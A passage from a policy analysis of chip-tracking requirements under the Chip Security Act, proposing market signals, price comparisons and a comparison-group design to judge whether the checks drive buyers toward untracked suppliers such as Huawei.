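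The Chip Security Act's first requirement would probably not apply until late 2027, and shipments in 2028 would still partly reflect older orders. One Malaysian analyst expected bookings for data centres already under construction to protect chip orders for six to twelve months after the November rule. What buyers ask for should change sooner than shipments do. The waiting times below are judgements based on how long orders, factories and new designs take.

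| Signal | When to read it | What would suggest that buyers are leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Public tenders | 6 to 12 months | Buyers ask for chips without tracking, or give it as a reason for rejecting American ones |
| Resale prices | 6 to 12 months | Legitimate buyers pay more for otherwise identical chips without the check |
| Shipments and rentals outside China | 2 years | Ungoverned suppliers gain share faster where the check applies |
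| New chip programmes | 5 years or more | Governments fund designs specifically to avoid the check, and customers buy them |

The price difference between chips with and without the check measures how strongly buyers object to it. If a chip costs $30,000 with the check and $30,300 without it, buyers will pay only about 1 percent more to avoid the check, and they would still choose a chip that has it if that chip performed much better. Officials would need prices from ordinary data centres, because smugglers would pay extra for an untracked chip anyway.

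Huawei's exports may grow simply because SMIC makes more chips, so measuring the effect of the features on shipments requires a comparison group. The Commerce Department could create one by requiring timed signals in some countries and accepting audits in similar ones. Suppose the share of ungoverned chips rose from 2 to 8 percent in the first group and from 2 to 6 percent in the second. About two percentage points of the rise might then be due to the signals, if licensing rules and prices were otherwise alike. The count should include computing power that customers rent from Huawei Cloud, because chip export figures could miss it.

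Before it collects the data, a government should decide what result would make it change the rule. For example, it might replace timed signals with audits in a region if the comparison indicated that the signals had driven away 5 percent of buyers within two years. Officials need a threshold well below the 22 percent break-even because customers who have rebuilt their software for another supplier may not return when the rule changes.
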